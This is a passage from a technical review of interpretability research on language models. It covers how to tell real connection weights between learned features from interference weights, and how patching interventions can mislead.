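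That model was a one-layer transformer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from it in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its "logit weights" are virtual weights that connect features to the scores of possible next tokens. They pass through both the MLP output and the residual stream, so they should contain interference. The histogram of the toy model's weights does look much like the histogram for a feature that responds to Hebrew, although the toy model's histogram covers all features and the other covers only one.

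Olah and colleagues then trained a second toy network from a different random seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were unrelated between the two, so a pair with a large interference weight in one network could have a small or negative one in the other. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed. Joshua Batson, who worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*, had earlier suspected interference because of a similar plot for two language models.

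We would expect this if the task determines the real weights and the accidental arrangement of directions determines the rest. It also suggests a test, but the test is awkward to apply to a large model because someone would have to train the model twice and match the features in one copy to those in the other. In the toy networks, the inputs are numbered, so the features match automatically.

### Two definitions of interference

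Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. The first is the difference between the learned weights and the ideal ones. The second is based on the loss, the error that training tries to minimise. Under this definition, a virtual weight is real if deleting it raises the loss, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

The two definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the learned weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2 by the first definition, but the whole weight is real by the second. They disagree more seriously about features that tend to occur together. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, and a network has only one dimension to store them in. It can give both features the same vector, of length 1/√2, which makes all four virtual weights 0.5. When the features are active, each output receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the correct value. Compared with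 an identity matrix, the two cross-connections are interference by the first definition. But they are real by the second, because deleting either one would halve an output.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), overlap between sparse, weakly correlated features acts as noise that the network has to filter out, but overlap between strongly correlated features can reinforce the signal, which the paper calls constructive interference. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) also takes the data into account, measuring interference as the overlap of two decoder vectors multiplied by the average product of the features' strengths. By this measure, two features that are never active together don't interfere, whatever the angle between them.

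Turner and colleagues adopt the second definition, the one that matches "irrelevant or harmful". The trained weights alone are not enough to apply either definition, because the first requires the ideal weights, which are unknown for any real language model, and the second requires data to measure the loss on.

Intuitively, interference weights are those that should disappear if we expanded the model to give every pair of features its own weight and then trained it further, because nothing would force them to exist any more. Olah and colleagues warn that, in practice, the model may gain slightly from keeping some interference weights if its features are not perfectly clean. It may also put new features into superposition or learn connections that it previously had no room for.

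### Why size does not separate them

Researchers cannot always exclude interference weights by ignoring small weights, because some interference weights are as large as real ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* found this overlap in a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Ignoring small weights might still work in the simplest toy networks. When Olah and colleagues later made each feature active only 0.1% of the time and trained for longer, the interference weights stayed below a clear upper limit.

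To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity circuit with ReLU(A*x* + *v*), where A is a random matrix and *v* is −0.1 for every output. They put 128 features into 16 dimensions, using separate matrices to compress and expand them. A divides the features into eight blocks and connects features only within a block. Many connections within blocks are missing too (the note gives the share present as 0.1 in one place and 0.5 in another), and the rest have random strengths between 0 and 1. Some real weights are therefore weak, and in the trained network these were the same size as interference weights.

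Olah and colleagues had trouble finding a version that behaved like this. In some versions, the two seeds always led to the same arrangement, and in others they led to two starkly different ones. Even the best version lost the desired properties when they trained it to convergence. Each of its 128 features is active 30% of the time, so about 38 are active at once. By comparison, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has about 88 active features out of 10 million. The example shows that real and interference weights can overlap in size, but gives little evidence of how often they do in language models. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note as preliminary work that a colleague might present at a lab meeting, and to put low confidence in its claims.

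The size of a virtual weight is also misleading because it depends on the length of the later feature's encoder vector. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* points out that sparse autoencoders usually normalise their decoder vectors but not their encoder vectors. The virtual weight is then the encoder vector's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A later feature with a long encoder vector therefore has large virtual weights from every earlier feature it overlaps with, though a higher activation threshold may cancel out the difference.

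Drori (2025) notes in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* that a typical feature is slightly sensitive to a great many earlier ones, and that these weak connections can have a large combined effect. In the example with 256 dimensions, suppose 100 earlier features are active at strength 1, each with a weight of about 0.06 and a random sign. Together they typically shift a later feature's pre-activation by about 0.6, which is nearly twice the largest single weight among the 16.8 million pairs. A threshold of 0.1 would delete most of these weights, even though their sum could decide whether the later feature fires.

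Some circuits compute entirely through widely spread weights. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 100 inputs, of which three are active at a time, to compute the logical AND of every pair. The network had only 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, rather than handling a few pairs and ignoring the other inputs. These weights were typically either about 0.1 or about −0.25, apparently at random.

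For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which of the two weights they have for each input. With a small positive bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, a neuron with a weight of 0.1 for both inputs outputs 0.25 when both are on, 0.15 when one is on and 0.05 when neither is. A neuron with a weight of −0.25 for either input outputs 0 whenever that input is on. Adding the outputs of the two groups with matching weights, subtracting those of the two groups with mixed weights and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The other active input adds noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it.

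Newgas found that every neuron contributed usefully to every output, even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair its own. This is a good reason not to assume that a dense table of connections without visible structure is mostly noise. It doesn't show that interference weights in language models are useful, because the weights studied were ordinary weights to neurons rather than virtual weights between features, and the inputs were not in superposition.

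### Better features would not remove the problem

Strange connections could be a sign of bad features. A feature that mixes two concepts will have connections that make sense for only one of them, and better features would fix that part of the problem.

They wouldn't remove interference, however. In the toy networks, the features are known exactly because they are the inputs themselves, yet most of the virtual weights between them are still interference. The rank bound also applies regardless of how the features were found, whenever the ideal circuit has more independent connections than the stream has dimensions. Turner and colleagues make the same argument about transformers, and they found interference in a trained one even between input tokens and next-token scores, where no features need to be extracted.

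Finding more features makes the practical problem worse, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs. Testing each virtual weight's effect on the loss would require a separate ablation for every pair. Olah and colleagues expect researchers will eventually need billions of features.

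The researchers suggest applying the loss test to a small sample of weights in a real model and using the results to judge methods that need less computation. In the toy setting, they counted a weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, then checked how well four simpler scores identified these weights. The scores were the size of the weight, how often the connection had any effect, and two that multiplied the weight by statistics of how strongly its features are active on data. The scores looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found. Missing a real weight does little harm if it hardly affects the loss, but can hide a circuit if the weight is important.

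## Combining weights with activations and interventions

A virtual weight is the same for every input. The simplest way to bring data in is to multiply it by a number that reflects how active its two features are on real text. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores of this kind. Let V_ij be the virtual weight from a source feature *i* to a later target feature *j*, and let *a*_i and *a*_j be their activations on a token. The *expected residual attribution* is

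ERA_ij = E[1(*a*_j > 0) *a*_i] V_ij

where E is the average over many tokens and 1(*a*_j > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. On any one token, the source adds *a*_i V_ij to the target's pre-activation through the residual stream. ERA is the average of this amount, with tokens where the target is inactive counted as zero.

The second score is *target-weighted* ERA:

TWERA_ij = (E[*a*_j *a*_i] / E[*a*_j]) V_ij

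The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by how active the target is. This weighting reduces the influence of tokens where the target is only weakly active, because a weakly active feature often responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

If two features are never active together, both scores are zero, however large the weight between them. This removes the large unused weights described in the previous section. But the scores can also raise very small weights. Suppose the weight is 0.05, the target is active on 10 tokens out of 1,000, and the source has an activation of 2 on each of those 10. TWERA is then 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which is higher than the TWERA for a weight of 1 whose source averages 0.05. ERA is 0.001 because it averages over all 1,000 tokens, so it tends to be higher for targets that are often active.

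An active target responds to changes in its input, so both scores roughly measure how much the target reads from the source. They don't measure use, because the target's activity may have no effect on the output. They also leave out everything that travels through attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on the "Say a game name" feature, whose largest virtual weights had mostly looked unrelated to games. Ranking the connections by TWERA kept the sensible ones, such as the link to Ultimate frisbee, and removed many of the others. This is fairly weak evidence that TWERA finds the connections the model uses, because features that are active on the same text tend to be about the same subject, so almost any ranking based on coactivation would look more sensible. The researchers also warn that many extremely small weights got high TWERA values, so the activation statistics did much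 more than filter out interference.

### Inhibition that scores zero

Suppose a source has a weight of −5 to its target and keeps the target inactive whenever the source is active. The two are then never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero, as they would be for a useless interference weight, even though this connection does suppress the target.

Partial inhibition can even reverse the ranking. Suppose two sources are each active at strength 1 on 100 of 1,000 tokens, and their targets would be active on all 100 without them. The first has a weight of −5 and silences its target on 98 of those tokens, so its ERA is −5 × 2/1,000 = −0.01. The second has a weight of −1 and silences its target on only 20, so its ERA is −1 × 80/1,000 = −0.08, which makes the weaker inhibitor appear eight times as important.

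Ameisen and colleagues expect any filter based on coactivation to miss connections like the first one. To find them, researchers would have to search the inactive features, and there are too many of those to check without a hypothesis, as there are with single prompts.

### Restricting the features to one task

Another way to reduce interference is to leave the weights unchanged and study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with *a* and *b* between 0 and 99. They kept the features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts. Their map for the 18-layer model contains 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion pairs in their largest transcoder for that model.

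Within this small set, most of the raw virtual weights made sense. Some features respond to one of the two numbers, for example one ending in 6. These feed "lookup table" features, which respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup table features feed features for properties of the answer, and the one for 6 and 9 also directly promotes answers ending in 5.

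The middle step is needed because a feature that takes its input directly from the features for the two numbers cannot respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to no other pair. Such a feature adds one contribution from each number, so its pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

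The weights became readable partly because the restriction removed every connection to features that play no part in addition. It also let the researchers describe the remaining features exactly, since a plot of a feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers shows everything the feature does on the task. When they had only samples of ordinary text, they thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it was a lookup table feature for 6 and 9.

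Unlike TWERA, this approach keeps inhibitory weights at full strength, even between features that are never active on the same prompt. But it can also keep interference weights, because two features can each be active on 10 prompts without ever being active on the same one. Few tasks have inputs that researchers can list in full. Ameisen and colleagues found the general connections between features mostly hard to understand, except in special cases such as addition.

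### Graphs for single prompts

An attribution graph uses activations from one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the possible next tokens. Each connection from a feature is that feature's activation multiplied by a weight that adds up all the direct routes to the target, including those through attention heads with their attention frozen. Each active feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming connections.

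Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove most of them. They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale each node's incoming connections to add up to 1. If P is the matrix of these values, P² gives the strength of all two-step routes between nodes, P³ gives that of all three-step routes, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is an entry of

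P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold. A similar rule for connections reduces their number about 500-fold.

For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows separate routes for the answer's last digit and its approximate size. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the activations of features for a number ending in 6, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, but the last digit matched 9+9. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the separate routes but doesn't show that the graph can predict exact answers.

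In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each graph and measured how much the later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked all the feature pairs in the same order. This suggests the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. But the comparison didn't distinguish positive effects from negative ones, and the researchers kept attention patterns frozen during the ablations, so they didn't test effects that work by redirecting attention.

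Some of the agreement was also nearly guaranteed. With attention frozen, a direct connection in the graph is a linear effect of one feature's decoder on another's encoder, and intervening on the first feature produces nearly the same effect by construction. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the indirect effects through other features match the predictions.

Such predictions become less accurate over many layers. When the researchers disturbed both the original model and its replacement, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The changes differed even more in size than in direction, possibly because the replacement doesn't recompute normalisation. So a long chain of features in a graph is a less reliable account of the original model than a short one.

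*Every Component Is a Lookup* traces connections for a single prompt without a replacement model. It follows credit backwards from the predicted token through the model's own attention heads and MLP layers, and labels each step through a head as Q-, K- or V-composition. In GPT-2 small, it recovered the three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described in the IOI circuit, each with the correct type of composition. The trace takes one run of the model, while testing the connections by intervention takes roughly one run per connection.

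### Patching activations and paths

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activation from this run, then substitutes it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps the model recall where the landmark is.

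This shows an effect on the output, which none of the scores above can do, but it doesn't show the route. *Path patching* narrows the replacement to one connection. Suppose an early layer has activations *a* on the first input and *a*′ on the second. In an ordinary patch, every later component receives *a*′. In path patching, only one chosen later layer receives it, while everything else that reaches that layer stays as it was. Ignoring normalisation, the later layer's pre-activations then change by

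W_in W_out (*a*′ − *a*)

which is the matrix of virtual weights multiplied by a difference that actually occurs between two inputs. Running the rest of the model shows whether the change gets past the layer's nonlinear units and reaches the output.

Testing all three kinds of composition for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes a lot of compute, about 28,500 runs for each pair of prompts. A negative result can also be misleading, because backup components sometimes become active when a researcher disrupts the main ones.

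### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

If features are directions, replacing a whole component's activation is too crude. Researchers can instead patch along a single direction *v* of length 1. To patch from input A into input B, they compute

patched activation = act_B + (*v* · act_A − *v* · act_B) *v*

The patch replaces the component of B's activation along *v* with A's and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a *v* for which the patch changes the model's output as intended.

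Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. In their example, three hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*, and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 + 0 + *x* = *x*. The third unit carries the signal. The first also encodes *x*, but its output weight is zero. The second has the largest output weight, but its value is always zero.

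Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third unit is unchanged. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which is *disconnected* from the output, and adds half of it to the second, which is *dormant*. Patching along either unit alone would not change the output.

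A transformer's MLP layers have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the MLP in layer 8 to look for a direction representing which name comes first in an IOI prompt. According to earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, this MLP contributes little to the task.

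Patching along the direction that DAS found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores shrank this reduction to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased the preference for the correct name. Most of the patch's effect therefore depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. It was even possible to find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

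DAS also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and this direction passed the same kind of check. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the direction that the mover heads' query matrices map to zero lowered the reduction only to 127.5%.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that sit between two communicating components. The layer's neurons usually carry some trace of the signal passing through the residual stream, and some combination of those neurons can write the signal back. They found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that didn't appear to store it. They recommend applying DAS to the residual stream, which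 everything at a token position has to pass through, and looking for evidence beyond the change in output.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly object that the test for an illusion also flags directions that are obviously right. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, so its direction is (0, 0, 1). Part of this direction has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along the remainder raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

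The 20% depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original code, patching along it changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. The third unit then passes the test, but so does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because removing its ineffective part leaves the same direction. With or without rescaling, the test does not distinguish the third unit from the misleading direction in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' broader conclusion about the toy example, but not the number they give.

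They also argue that nothing prevents real activations from varying along directions that the next matrix ignores. A direction that accurately describes how activations vary across inputs will usually have an ineffective part, so finding one does not prove that the direction is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A change in preference can look large even when the probabilities barely move. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the change in preference because several components often contribute to the same task, so three patches of this size would be enough to change the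 answer. For the factual recall experiments, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Such a direction might only make the model repeat the answer from the other prompt, and it would probably not generalise.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and, like Makelov and colleagues, found that patching the residual stream after layer 8 usually changed the answer, while patching the MLP hardly ever did. The two groups disagree about what a successful patch along the MLP direction would mean. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel, in which case the patch would separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights.

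The patch is good evidence that a direction can control the output, but much weaker evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs. In the three-unit example, the second unit is zero on every input, and the patch sets it to 2. The effect comes from a value outside the unit's normal range, so it doesn't show that the network uses the direction in the sense defined at the start.

### Interventions outside the normal range

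Patching often produces activations outside the network's normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, *r*) into (*r*, 0) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box lined up with the axes.

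Each coordinate has a normal value here, but the combination is new. In the earlier example of a neuron that activates only when *f* and *c* are both present, patching *f* into a text that contains *c* would activate it even if the two never occur together in real text.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in practice and found that DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and patches based on the average difference between two groups of inputs all moved activations away from their normal distribution. The shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. It is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, which may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason or change behaviour that nobody is measuring. They reduced the shift by penalising it during training, which didn't make the interventions less accurate in a language model with 7 billion parameters.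 But the penalty applies to harmless shifts as well as harmful ones.

Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones is harder. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags patched activations that lie far from the normal distribution and classifies them as pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that distance is a good indicator of harm.

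The researchers added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, each pathway is a ReLU unit whose threshold is slightly higher than anything the test prompts produce, so it stays inactive unless an intervention pushes the model out of its normal state. The researchers could then turn the pathways off to check whether a successful intervention had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

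Two common measures of distance from normal activations did little to identify the successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, these successes were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the other successes were. A third measure, similar to the one in *reward-lens*, gave inconsistent results.

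In their own test, Liu and Chen limit every neuron downstream of the patch to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the patch's effect disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When the pathway used an unusual combination of normal values, the score in the three larger models dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version that also compares combinations of neurons did better in most cases, but not reliably.

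The experiments partly support both sides of the earlier dispute. When hidden pathways were present, DAS tended to find them. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons out of their normal ranges, 81–100% of DAS's successful interventions got most of their effect from them. In GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%. But Liu and Chen had added those pathways to the models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal ranges.

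Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it would normally find and the directions in which activations vary most. When they patched the final token, about 30% of DAS's remaining successes on verb agreement depended on abnormal activity. These successes may rely on a wrong mechanism, but this can't be confirmed because nobody knows the right one in an unmodified model. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia aren't conclusive either, because the test often misses pathways that keep every neuron within its usual range.

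## Scoring the connections of a one-layer language model

Interventions are easier to check in a model small enough that researchers can score every connection on real text and remove a large sample of them one at a time. Turner, Wu and Batson did this with a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* to find interference weights in a model trained on ordinary text.

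### One layer, 331 million weights

The transformer has 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its single layer has four attention heads followed by an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It reads up to 1,024 tokens and predicts the next one from a vocabulary of 4,096. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out normalisation, so nothing rescales what one component writes to the stream before another reads it.

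They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP layer and left the attention heads unchanged. This let them multiply out the matrices between every pair of endpoints. The endpoints are input tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and *logits*, the scores for possible next tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities. The resulting virtual weights fall into six families.

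| Family | What one weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or its position to a logit | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or its position to a feature | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An attended token or its position to a logit, through one head | 83.9 million |
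| Tokens→OV→Features | An attended token or its position to a feature, through one head | 83.9 million |
| QK | Two tokens or positions, contributing to one head's attention score | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million connection weights in total, over 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters. These weights can't vary independently, because they are all products of those parameters. The weights and the transcoder's error on each token together reproduce the original model's output exactly. The researchers add the error back when they run the model, but their scores don't cover it.

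### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give a weight one score for how much it changes the model's predictions and another for whether the change improves them.

*Effectiveness* estimates how far the model's predicted probability distribution shifts when the weight is removed, as measured by KL divergence. It is expressed in nats, like the model's loss. If the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1% less probability.

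Let *a* be the vector of contributions that the weight makes to the 4,096 logits on one token of text, and let *p* be the model's probabilities for the next token. Effectiveness is

½ E[Var_p(*a*)]

where E is the average over the text and Var_p is the variance of the entries of *a*, weighted by the probabilities in *p*. If a weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the softmax ignores such a shift. The variance can also be written as *a*ᵀF*a*, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, so the researchers call the score Fisher effectiveness.

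For a weight *w* from a source with activation *s* to a single logit *j*, the formula becomes

½ *w*² E[*s*² *p*_j(1 − *p*_j)]

Because the average on the right doesn't contain *w*, the researchers could collect the averages for all these weights in one pass over about 537 million tokens and multiply each by *w*²/2 afterwards.

A large weight can have almost no effect when the token's probability, *p*_j, is tiny. Suppose a weight adds 0.5 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 0.2. Its estimated effect on that prediction is ½ × 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.02 nats. A weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million has an estimated effect of 0.0000005 nats, which is 40,000 times smaller. The other paths have already made that token so unlikely that doubling or tripling its probability barely changes the prediction.

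Effectiveness therefore comes closer than ERA and TWERA to measuring use. In practice, Turner and colleagues find the scores quite similar and advise against giving the change much importance.

Effectiveness improves on ERA and TWERA in one respect by counting inhibitory weights that keep their targets off. It can do this because, for a weight that ends at a feature, the researchers recalculate the feature's activation without the weight, then estimate how the difference would affect the predictions.

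Scoring a QK weight involves calculating how removing its contribution to one attention score would redistribute the head's attention. The weight scores zero if it only moves attention between tokens that have the same effect on later components. This part of the calculation is rougher than the rest because it assumes that the shift turns no feature on or off and treats repeated occurrences of a token in the same text as independent.

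*Helpfulness* is the average change in the loss when a weight is absent, so it is positive for a weight that improves the predictions. For a weight that ends at a logit, it equals

E[log(1 − *p*_j(1 − e^(−*sw*))) + *sw* · 1(*j* comes next)]

where the last factor is 1 if token *j* is the one that actually follows and 0 otherwise.

The weight in the earlier example adds 0.5 to a token's logit, raising its probability from 0.13 to 0.2. When that token comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.42 nats. When another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by 0.08 nats. If the token follows in 20% of these cases, the weight lowers the loss by 0.018 nats on average. If it follows in only 10%, the weight raises the average loss by 0.032 nats. The weight's effectiveness is 0.02 either way, because effectiveness depends on the model's predictions and not on which token actually follows.

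Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to establish even whether a weight helps or hurts on average. With the formula above, this takes fairly little computation for weights that end at a logit. It takes a lot for the other families, so the researchers measured helpfulness only for their worked examples and for random samples, using a billion tokens for the samples.

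### A large weight that can only do harm

The training data includes some academic titles in capital letters. The researchers took the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, from these titles. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E".

Three paths contribute to the model's prediction of "E". The direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. But all three score "E" fairly highly, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

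The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. The last term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero for this weight, and the rest of the formula is negative whenever the weight is positive. So the weight can only raise the loss, but it raises it very little because the other paths make "utions" very unlikely. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

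The 4,096 by 4,096 direct weights between tokens have to share the stream's 256 dimensions, so training could not set them independently. If it could have, there would have been no reason for this weight to be large.

When Turner and colleagues rank the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" drops out of the top and "E" rises to second. "T" comes first, and it does follow "IN" more often than "E" does. The other leading tokens are also capitalised and could plausibly continue a word after "IN". Ranking these top weights by helpfulness gives much the same order.

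The raw weights also greatly understate how much the connections differ. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest, and effectiveness values span ten orders of magnitude.

### Three transcoder features

Large weights are sometimes a good guide. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights point to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters in the computer's encoding. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". The largest weights are very helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness barely changes the results. A researcher who looked only at the weights would have reached the right conclusion about this feature, but could not have known that relying on them was safer here than for "IN".

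Ranking by effectiveness works less well for a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest raw weights point to tokens in Arabic script, and these connections are either ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves them down the list. But some harmful weights stay near the top, mixed in with helpful ones, because effectiveness doesn't measure whether a change in the predictions is an improvement.

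A third feature fires strongly on newlines and weakly on some other whitespace. Its strongest activations all occur in blocks of repeated declarations in code. The largest positive weights to this feature come from positions in the text, and the strongest negative weights come from the whitespace tokens. The newline token's weight is one of many weak positive ones, although one would expect it to be large.

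The position weights matter little. Position reaches the feature both directly and through the attention heads, but these two inputs nearly cancel on real text, where plotting one against the other gives a slope of −0.993. The remainder is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input required for the feature to fire.

The rest of the input comes from the current token and the tokens the heads attend to. Newlines and other whitespace attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and receive similar amounts of input from them. But the other whitespace tokens have negative direct weights, so the feature needs more input from attention to activate on them. The attention input therefore indicates that the text is the right kind of code, and the direct weights keep the feature from activating on most tokens other than newlines.

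Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature needs a total of at least 3 to fire and attention supplies 5 at both a newline and a tab. If the newline's direct weight is 0.2 and the tab's is −4, the totals are 5.2 and 1, so the feature fires only on the newline. The tab's weight is the informative one because it keeps the feature off, while the newline's weight barely changes the total.

The effectiveness ranking improves considerably on the raw list by putting the newline and the negative whitespace weights at the top. It doesn't explain the feature by itself, so the researchers also had to measure how the position inputs vary together and how much input the attention layer supplies to different kinds of tokens.

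### Removing weights

To see whether these examples are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights have almost no influence on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights are mixed. At the top, all the sampled weights are helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw weight size separates helpful from harmful weights much less consistently, and both kinds occur across the whole range of sizes.

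They then removed weights from the full model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they hadn't used to compute the scores.

| Weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 8.32, compared with 3.38 for the trained model. Removing 85% of the virtual weights therefore undoes about 1.4% of this improvement. Removing the smallest weights instead does much more damage at every level, except for the negative weights from features to logits.

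This is good evidence that most virtual weights hardly matter, even jointly, on text like the training data. But 50 million weights is still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers cut the virtual weights down to roughly that number of parameters, about 1% of all the virtual weights, the model performed much worse.

### Why so many weights remain

Effectiveness might be a poor guide to which weights to keep. To check this, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 7,765 weights and measured their helpfulness directly. Of these, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. The 47.6% alone doesn't show that nearly half the weights help, because weights that make no real difference would also split roughly evenly between positive and negative. But tens of percent of all weights were helpful even when the researchers counted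 only those whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so any score that selected a much smaller set would discard some helpful weights.

Many of these weights help only slightly. In the sample, the most helpful 2.43% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller share would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model, which might be worthwhile if each one were easy to understand. However, these figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. The total harm in the sample is only about a thirteenth of the total benefit, so interference accounts for only a small part of the weights' effect on the loss, even though it makes them much harder to read.

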